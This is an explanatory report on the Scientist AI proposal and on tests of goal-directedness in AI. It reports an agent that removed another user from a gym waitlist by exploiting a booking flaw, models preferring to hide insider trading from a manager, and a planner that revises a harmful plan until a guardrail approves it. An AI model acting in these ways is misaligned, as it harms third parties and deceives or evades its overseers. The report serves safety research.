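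Bengio and colleagues exclude this with a symmetry condition. Nothing in the prior distinguishes left from right, so a predictor without a preference should give the same answers when the two are swapped. The probability it gives to a step right from position 3 must equal the probability it gives to a step left from position −3. The predictor that steers toward 5 gives 0.75 and 0.25, so it fails. But a predictor that steers toward 0 gives 0.25 in both cases and passes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition excludes only preferences that break a symmetry.

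They prove that the Bayesian posterior satisfies the condition. They don't expect a partly trained network to satisfy it, because its errors won't be symmetrical, so they require only that the training process treat mirror-image predictors alike. They leave open exactly how this formal condition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

### Harm that takes many errors

The network will never match the posterior perfectly, so the safety argument has to cover imperfect predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Their argument is:

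1. The harm requires many errors that fit together.
2. Before training, predictors that make such errors are rare among predictors with any given loss.
3. Training doesn't make them much more common among predictors with the same loss.
4. So training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

They illustrate the first two steps with a guardrail for a mental health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users would take 100 bad replies to each, and that the guardrail would have to approve all 10,000. If 1% of predictors would approve any given bad reply, and these errors are independent, the share that would approve all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

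Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But assuming independence makes an enormous difference to the share. If one predictor in 100,000 has wrongly learned that flattery never hurts anyone, that single mistake could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share would be 10⁻⁵.

An optimizer that arose inside the network during training could also coordinate errors, since a single objective would produce all of them. Bengio and colleagues reply that the pattern of errors is rare whatever produces it. But counting the errors doesn't measure how rare a single mechanism that produces them all would be, and training often favors compact mechanisms. This reply looks like the weakest part of the argument. They concede in an appendix that their estimate of rarity could break down if the harmful errors lie in directions where a network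 can vary widely with little change in its loss.

The first step also limits the argument to disasters that require coordination, so the argument doesn't apply when one wrong approval is enough to cause a disaster.

### The bound

Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands with similar loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. They prove that, at every point in training,

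P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The following numbers are invented and describe a single point in training.

| Loss | Dangerous before training, per million | Dangerous in training, per million | Increase | Chance that the predictor is in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 3 times | 10% |
| Medium | 4 | 20 | 5 times | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 4 | 2 times | 60% |

R_shell is 4 per million and C_bad is 5, so the bound is 20 per million, or one in 50,000. The actual probability in this example is lower, at 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.7 per million, because the bound combines the worst figures from all the bands.

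Comparing predictors with the same loss makes sense because training is supposed to make useful abilities more common. Networks that can write English, for example, are extremely rare before training and normal afterward, but they also have a lower loss. The bound concerns only what training does beyond lowering the loss. Since the rules forbid any reward for consequences, Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor dangerous predictors only by accident, for instance if they are easier for training to reach.

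Bengio and colleagues describe the short proof as just algebra once C_bad is assumed to be finite. If C_bad were 250,000 in the example, the bound would be 1 and therefore uninformative. Neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so sampling them would reveal little about the low bands, where a useful predictor would be. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors at particular levels of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

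### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A predictor might represent a danger internally but not mention it when asked. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one most probable according to the system's own beliefs. Developers can't see those beliefs, so they reward true answers instead. If a camera works throughout training, a system that reports what the camera shows would get the same score as a system that reports what it believes. If someone later steals a painting and tampers with the camera so that the painting still appears on the screen, only the second system would report the theft.

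Bengio and colleagues offer a partial solution. For harder questions, the Explainer writes a chain of statements, and the predictor gives each one a probability. The answer depends on those probabilities, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should increase the loss. They accept that some of what the network represents may never appear in such statements. Bengio says in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

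That would be enough for a guardrail if the predictor treated missing knowledge as uncertainty, because the scaffold could then block the action, but not if the predictor confidently gave a low probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor would have to do this many times, in a coordinated way, to be dangerous, so the bound covers this case. The system's safety then depends on dangerous predictors being rare rather than on its explanations being complete.

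An honest predictor can still be misused, since a forecast of which cyberattack will work is useful to an attacker. The guardrail might withhold the forecast, but the theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the earlier 2025 version of the proposal, argues that a well-meaning user who asks how to cure cancer might also get a plan that includes building an agent to do it. A guardrail could catch this only if its definition of harm covered the results of following the plan.

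### What nobody has built or proved

The paper lists requirements for the program that converts text into statements, but doesn't provide the program itself. The program would have to sort an enormous amount of text into measurements and claims. That is a big task, even if Bengio is right that making AI honest requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data, as he said in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues think experiments that do so could provide useful evidence.

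In arguing that the predictor would be accurate, they assume that training converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask. They also assume that the predictor will learn what "x is true" means in fields where the data are almost all claims. They give reasons to expect this, including that a single fact can explain what many people say about it, but they present it as something to test.

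Even a perfect match with the posterior wouldn't guarantee safety. The data might contain too little information about a hazard, and a series of small risks could add up. For example, each answer might raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, far below the guardrail's limit. If the effects add, 1,000 such answers raise the log-odds by 10, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the whole series of approved answers stays within the overall limit.

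*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also objects that a system can't learn what causes what from observations alone. This is correct unless the system has causal assumptions, as the barometer example showed. A commenter replied that some of these are easy to find, for example that causes come before effects. The data can also include experiments that people have already run, which would teach a predictor about interventions it never made. The predictor still couldn't choose the next experiment, which was part of Gwern's case for agents. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold gather information and define success as a more accurate answer.

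### Agency in the scaffold

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't. In Lu and Bengio's description, the scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the predictor estimates their consequences. If the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The installation goes ahead only if these estimates meet fixed thresholds.

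A scaffold that installs whichever of several patches a predictor rates most likely to work would install a different one if the patches' effects were different, so it is an agent by the definition used in this report. In effect, it does Karnofsky's calculation and then carries out the result. But this design puts the goal in ordinary code, where people can read it and change it without retraining anything.

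This advantage shrinks if the code calls another AI model to make the plans, as the design allows, because that model may have its own goals. The model could also revise a rejected harmful plan until the guardrail approves it. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 versions gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The safety bound doesn't cover this, because it concerns errors that arise in training the predictor, not a planner's search for those errors.

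The guardrail also depends on how harm is defined. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the waitlist. A good predictor could easily have forecast that someone would lose their place, but the guardrail would have stopped the agent only if somebody had listed this as a harm. Lu and Bengio recommend combining the predictor with other controls, such as limits on what an agent can access and independent checks that it has permission to act.

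LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety case doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor, and that LawZero is now working on such agents. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, Bengio believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter.

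In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed overviews of the design and a study of existing language models, but no results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

### Predictors as guardrails

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary language models as predictors for agents doing computer tasks with safety rules. In one condition, the agent could consult the predictor about an action's consequences and then take any action. In another, the system checked each eligible action and sent it back for revision if the predictor forecast a violation. Each agent used the same underlying model to act and to predict. The table shows changes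 in points, on scales from 0 to 100, compared with the same agent without a predictor.

| Model | Safety adherence with advice | Safety adherence with blocking | Task completion with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −3.41 | +8.29 | −1.22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −1.87 | +10.09 | −8.43 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +0.61 | +2.69 | +0.09 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +2.61 | +5.78 | −4.66 |

Advice made two of the agents less safe. Blocking made all four safer, but three of them completed fewer tasks, and the agents used more than six times as many tokens on average. Blocking had less consistent results in a simulation of household tasks, where the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM.

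Forecasting errors caused some of the trouble. The predictors were often accurate overall but missed many of the risky actions, and most got worse the further ahead they predicted. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that calls every action safe is right 95% of the time but useless as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues anticipate this problem and require that training give enough weight to the questions a predictor must answer when used as a guardrail.

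Better forecasts wouldn't prevent every unsafe action, however. When the agents consulted the predictor on the computer tasks, they changed their planned action about nine times in ten, but safety improved in at most a fifth of the cases that Zhao and colleagues assessed. Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions. Similarly, the household agents that Che and colleagues trained on mismatched observations still improved. Stopping to consider a warning may make an agent more careful, whatever the warning's content. Even when Zhao and colleagues supplied predictions that they had verified in a sandbox, the agents broke safety rules later in the task.

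## How to test whether a system pursues a goal

People who argue for building a predictor with no stake in outcomes assume that we can tell whether a system has such a stake. The definition of an agent suggests that we can test for one by changing what an action leads to, making sure the system can find out, and seeing whether its behavior changes. The thermostat failed this test because it behaved the same way after someone connected it to an air conditioner.

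### A mouse on ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn this idea into a formal definition. They call a system an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a company will change its price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to prices, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't grow if the pipe gets wider.

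Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The causal diagram is:

choice → position → cheese

A mouse that chooses to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows how that probability changes when an experimenter moves the cheese or makes the ice more slippery.

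| Change | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese is usually on the left (0.9) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Mouse slips three quarters of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both changes | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In the first row, a clockwork mouse that always rolls to the right would also get the cheese 70% of the time. Only the other rows distinguish it from a mouse that is trying to get the cheese.

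In the formal version, the diagram also includes the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. If changing one of these chances alone changes the decision rule, the experimenter draws an arrow from that chance to the rule. Two more experiments show what the mouse is acting for. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese will stop responding to how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. If the ice instead sends the mouse left or right at random, regardless of what it chooses, the mouse has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. A mouse that still turned toward the cheese would be reacting by reflex.

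Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments recover the correct diagram if agents make the best choice after every change and always break ties the same way. Real animals and AI systems don't meet these conditions, so the results are evidence rather than proof.

The mouse also has to know about the change, for instance from repeated trials. If someone secretly moves the cheese, even a very hungry mouse will go the wrong way. This requirement affects which systems count as agents. A thermostat can't learn that its heater now cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its designers together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A trained language model is easier to test because the tester can often describe the change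 in its prompt.

The test can also expose mistakes in a design before anyone builds the system. Researchers had suggested rewarding a news recommender for the clicks that a model of its users predicts, rather than for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people started reacting to articles differently, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The recommender could therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

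### Goals as a way of predicting behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can reasonably attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this way of explaining behavior the intentional stance. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this idea by measuring how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume it has a certain goal.

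Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. A forecaster who knows nothing about mice gives each direction a probability of one half and has an expected log loss of 0.69. A second forecaster assumes the mouse is after the cheese but may be bad at getting it. The best forecast of this kind gives a probability of 0.8 to the side with the cheese, and its expected loss is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness toward the cheese is the difference between the two losses, 0.19.

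| Chance that the mouse goes toward the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They also show that the score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. In a small simulation in which an agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff, the score fell as they made the target larger. More policies then did well, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the target.

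The score depends on which outcome is being tested. Any program without randomness is perfectly goal-directed toward its own outputs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be pointless. The score also covers only the situations in which someone has observed the system. A toy that rolls toward the smell of cheese would get the full 0.69, although it might keep doing so after the cheese had become poisonous. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's could distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behavior.

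### How fully models use their abilities

A low score may mean that a system isn't trying or that it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with the best result its abilities would allow:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

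In one test, researchers asked a model to build the tallest tower it could from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The measurements were noisy, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. The researchers first gave the model the simpler job of estimating one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made similar errors and always used the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. The model's score is its improvement over random towers divided by the simulated builder's improvement. In a hypothetical example where random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 16.8 cm and the model's towers 16.2 cm, the score would be 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

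In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most fell short of a full score even though no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models often took too few measurements of the blocks' heights when estimating them was only one step in a larger task. Motivational prompts helped only a little.

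This doesn't necessarily mean the models cared less about the larger task, which also required them to keep track of several blocks and decide when an estimate was good enough. The test with one block didn't fully measure those abilities. These models are also much weaker than current ones. The method is still useful because it helps us avoid treating every failure as a lack of effort, but it applies only to a goal that someone has given the model.

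### A key without a door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behavior with measurements inside the model. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a grid toward a goal square, one step at a time. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

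In some grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked its way, and it did so every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs. This is an intervention test, and the model mostly passed it. However, 75% of its wrong moves in these grids were toward the useless key. Other grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up that key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt's goal therefore explains most, but not all, of what the model did.

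To find out why the model made mistakes, the researchers trained a probe, a small network that reconstructs the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps showed roughly where the model and the goal were but were less accurate about walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. In many of its mistakes, then, the model may still have been pursuing the goal, but with an inaccurate map of the grid.

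Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real grid better than they fit the reconstructed maps, so the probe must have missed some of the information the model used.

### The belief-action gap

In October 2026, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured how far a model's actions depart from what its own beliefs and preferences would recommend. They used gpt-oss-20b again, on a fixed 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door, and analyzed 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions. For each decision, they did the following:

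1. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door. This gave a probability for each possible state.
2. They estimated how much the model valued each state by finding the values that best explained its moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.
3. They calculated the expected value of each move. The belief-action gap is the highest of these values minus the value of the move the model actually made.

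Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.7 that the model is at square A and 0.3 that it is at square B. Moving up is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, while moving left is worth 1 from either. The expected values are 1.4 for up and 1 for left, so a model that moves left has a gap of 0.4.

The researchers compared moves that the model made after reasoning with moves they forced it to make immediately.

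| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Expected gain from knowing the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to the best ones given its estimated beliefs and values, even though those beliefs became less certain. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from a better understanding of the grid.

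The size of the improvement is less certain, because the estimated values did not predict the model's moves very well. On states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. The values come from the model's own moves, so a better fit tends to make the gap smaller and may explain part of the drop.

Other results from the same study don't depend on the estimated values. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. At some of these points, they also asked it factual questions about the grid. Only 14 of the 682 changes in its preferred move came with a change in which questions it answered correctly. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that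 way.

When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, adding a sentence to its written reasoning that endorsed its second choice made it switch every time. But steering its internal activity toward a particular move worked in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random change, even though the researchers steered at a place where they could read how decided the model was. So being able to read something from a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it to act.

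### Different beliefs and goals, same behavior

A mouse that always goes right might want the cheese and believe it is on the right, or might want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the left. Putting the cheese in plain view would show which explanation is correct. Telling such explanations apart is harder when the belief is about what causes what.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) discusses a medical AI that has learned exactly how well each treatment works in one group of patients. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Half the patients have low blood pressure. Treatment A cures 80% of them and 40% of the others, while treatment B cures 65% of patients regardless of blood pressure. The AI therefore gives A to patients with low blood pressure and B to everyone else. It then moves to a clinic where every patient takes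 a drug that lowers blood pressure.

| What the AI believes | Expected cures with A | Expected cures with B | Its choice in the new clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure makes A work | 80% | 65% | A |
| Physical fitness lowers blood pressure and makes A work | 60% | 65% | B |

According to the second belief, the drug doesn't make anyone fitter, so A still works for 80% of one half and 40% of the other. The AI's goal is the same in both rows, and in the first clinic both beliefs led to the same choices. As with the barometer, you can't tell from records of the old situation what an intervention will do.

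Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes still rule out some of the AI's possible choices. This is easier if the new condition was already common in the old records, or if the observer has watched the AI in several environments. But if the AI learns that something about the patients has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choices.

These limits apply to learning about a system only by watching it. The theorems on extracting world models show that an experimenter who intervenes can learn much more, at least about an agent that chooses well and has a known goal. A safety tester may also only need to show that no combination of beliefs and goals that fits the evidence would lead to a dangerous action, without identifying the correct combination.

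Interventions can also distinguish a habit from an action taken for its effect. A dog may whine at the door to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or just because whining has led to playing in the garden before. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) proposes watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly skeptical. Continued whining would suggest a habit. The paper recommends testing language models in the same way, with nearly identical scenarios that give the model different beliefs.

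### Goals that come from the prompt

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a test like this on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In a fictional scenario, an AI trader has used inside information, and its manager asks whether it had any. Gemma's preference for hiding the information was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it than when the manager did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. When the question was framed negatively, the differences were much smaller, at 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen. Still, whether hiding the information could mislead anyone affected what the models preferred to say.

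It is less clear whose goal this was. Telling the trader to maximize returns raised Gemma's preference for hiding the information by another 12 points when hiding it protected the profits. The same instruction raised that preference by 3 points when hiding the information would lose the profits, although a trader who cared about profits should then have become more open. This comparison was exploratory, and checks of whether the models had registered the payoffs gave poor results. Telling the models exactly how to mislead the manager had a much larger effect than giving them only a goal and a reason to do so, adding 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment has yet shown that a deceptive goal belongs to a model rather than coming from its prompt or training data.

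In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model for representations of the goals in its prompt. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of small programming tasks, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome, and studied its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text. A small share of the heads carried a representation of the next task before the model started writing the code for it. When the researchers inserted this representation while the model was working in a different programming language, the model wrote code for the same task in that language up to 96% of the time.

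When the researchers changed what these heads read from the task list, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. It seems to have kept looking up what to do in the prompt rather than simply storing the task until it had finished. Sen Sharma and colleagues say that whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a goal has to be a single state that lasts until the work is done.

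That requirement seems too strict. Anscombe's shopper is still shopping if his wife wrote the list and he checks it at every shelf. A system can likewise pursue a goal that comes from its prompt, but saying that the model has this goal in general would be misleading. A tester would have to show that the model aims at the same result under many different prompts to support the last of the four claims about language models, that a model has goals of its own.

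Shkolnikov's standard is stricter, because it also treats what a model learned in training as coming from outside the model. But every trained system gets its behavior from its training and its inputs, so it is hard to see what evidence could meet it. It is more useful to ask how widely a goal appears across prompts, since developers can deal with a goal that depends on one prompt by changing that prompt, which won't work if the goal appears under every prompt.

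### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that a goal can be described in endless ways. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. On Dennett's view, several such descriptions can be equally good if they all predict what the mouse does. If there is no cheese in the grid, MacDermott's measure gives every mouse a score of zero, however much it wants cheese. When two mice compete, each one's best move depends on the other's, so the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

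Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They think this is because networks can carry out the same goal in many different ways. They recommend studying how goal-directed behavior develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

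Some of these problems have practical answers. If two descriptions of a goal predict different behavior, researchers can test them, for example by replacing the cheese with other food. If they predict the same behavior in every situation that matters, we may not need to choose between them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero when there is no cheese shows only a lack of evidence. The experiment with the classifiers used raw weights, while Sen Sharma's team found a usable representation by studying a model's activity as it ran.

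Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the observer chooses which outcome to ask about and how to describe it. But after that choice, whether the mouse turns around when the cheese moves is a fact about the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

### What evidence each description needs

The table gives the evidence needed for four common ways of describing an AI system.

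| Description | Evidence needed | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts an outcome | It gives probabilities for the outcome, which people can compare with what happens | "The model predicts rain, and it rained on 60% of the days when it gave a probability of 0.6." |
| It was optimized for an outcome | A record of the score that developers used to train or select it | "Developers optimized the chatbot for high user ratings." |
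| It controls a quantity | The quantity returns to its target after a disturbance, but not when someone disconnects the system | "The thermostat controls the temperature, and it brought the room back to 20°C after someone opened a window." |
| It pursues an outcome | When the system can learn that its actions have different effects, it changes them in ways that still lead to the outcome | "When prompted to reach a square, the agent pursued that goal, fetching a key if a door blocked the way and usually ignoring it if there was no door." |

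Evidence that a system behaves in a certain way may not show that it pursues a particular goal. For example, a chatbot optimized for user ratings might flatter people out of habit. To show that it pursues high ratings, one would need further evidence, such as that it stops flattering users after learning that they give low ratings for flattery.

A sentence attributing a goal to a system should also name the right system and identify the goal's source, if known. If an agent keeps trying only because its scaffold restarts it after each failure, the model and scaffold together pursue the goal. If the goal was in the prompt, the sentence can include "when prompted to." If the only evidence is that a file is gone and the log contains the command that deleted it, it is better to write "The model produced a command that deleted the file" than "The model wanted to delete the file."
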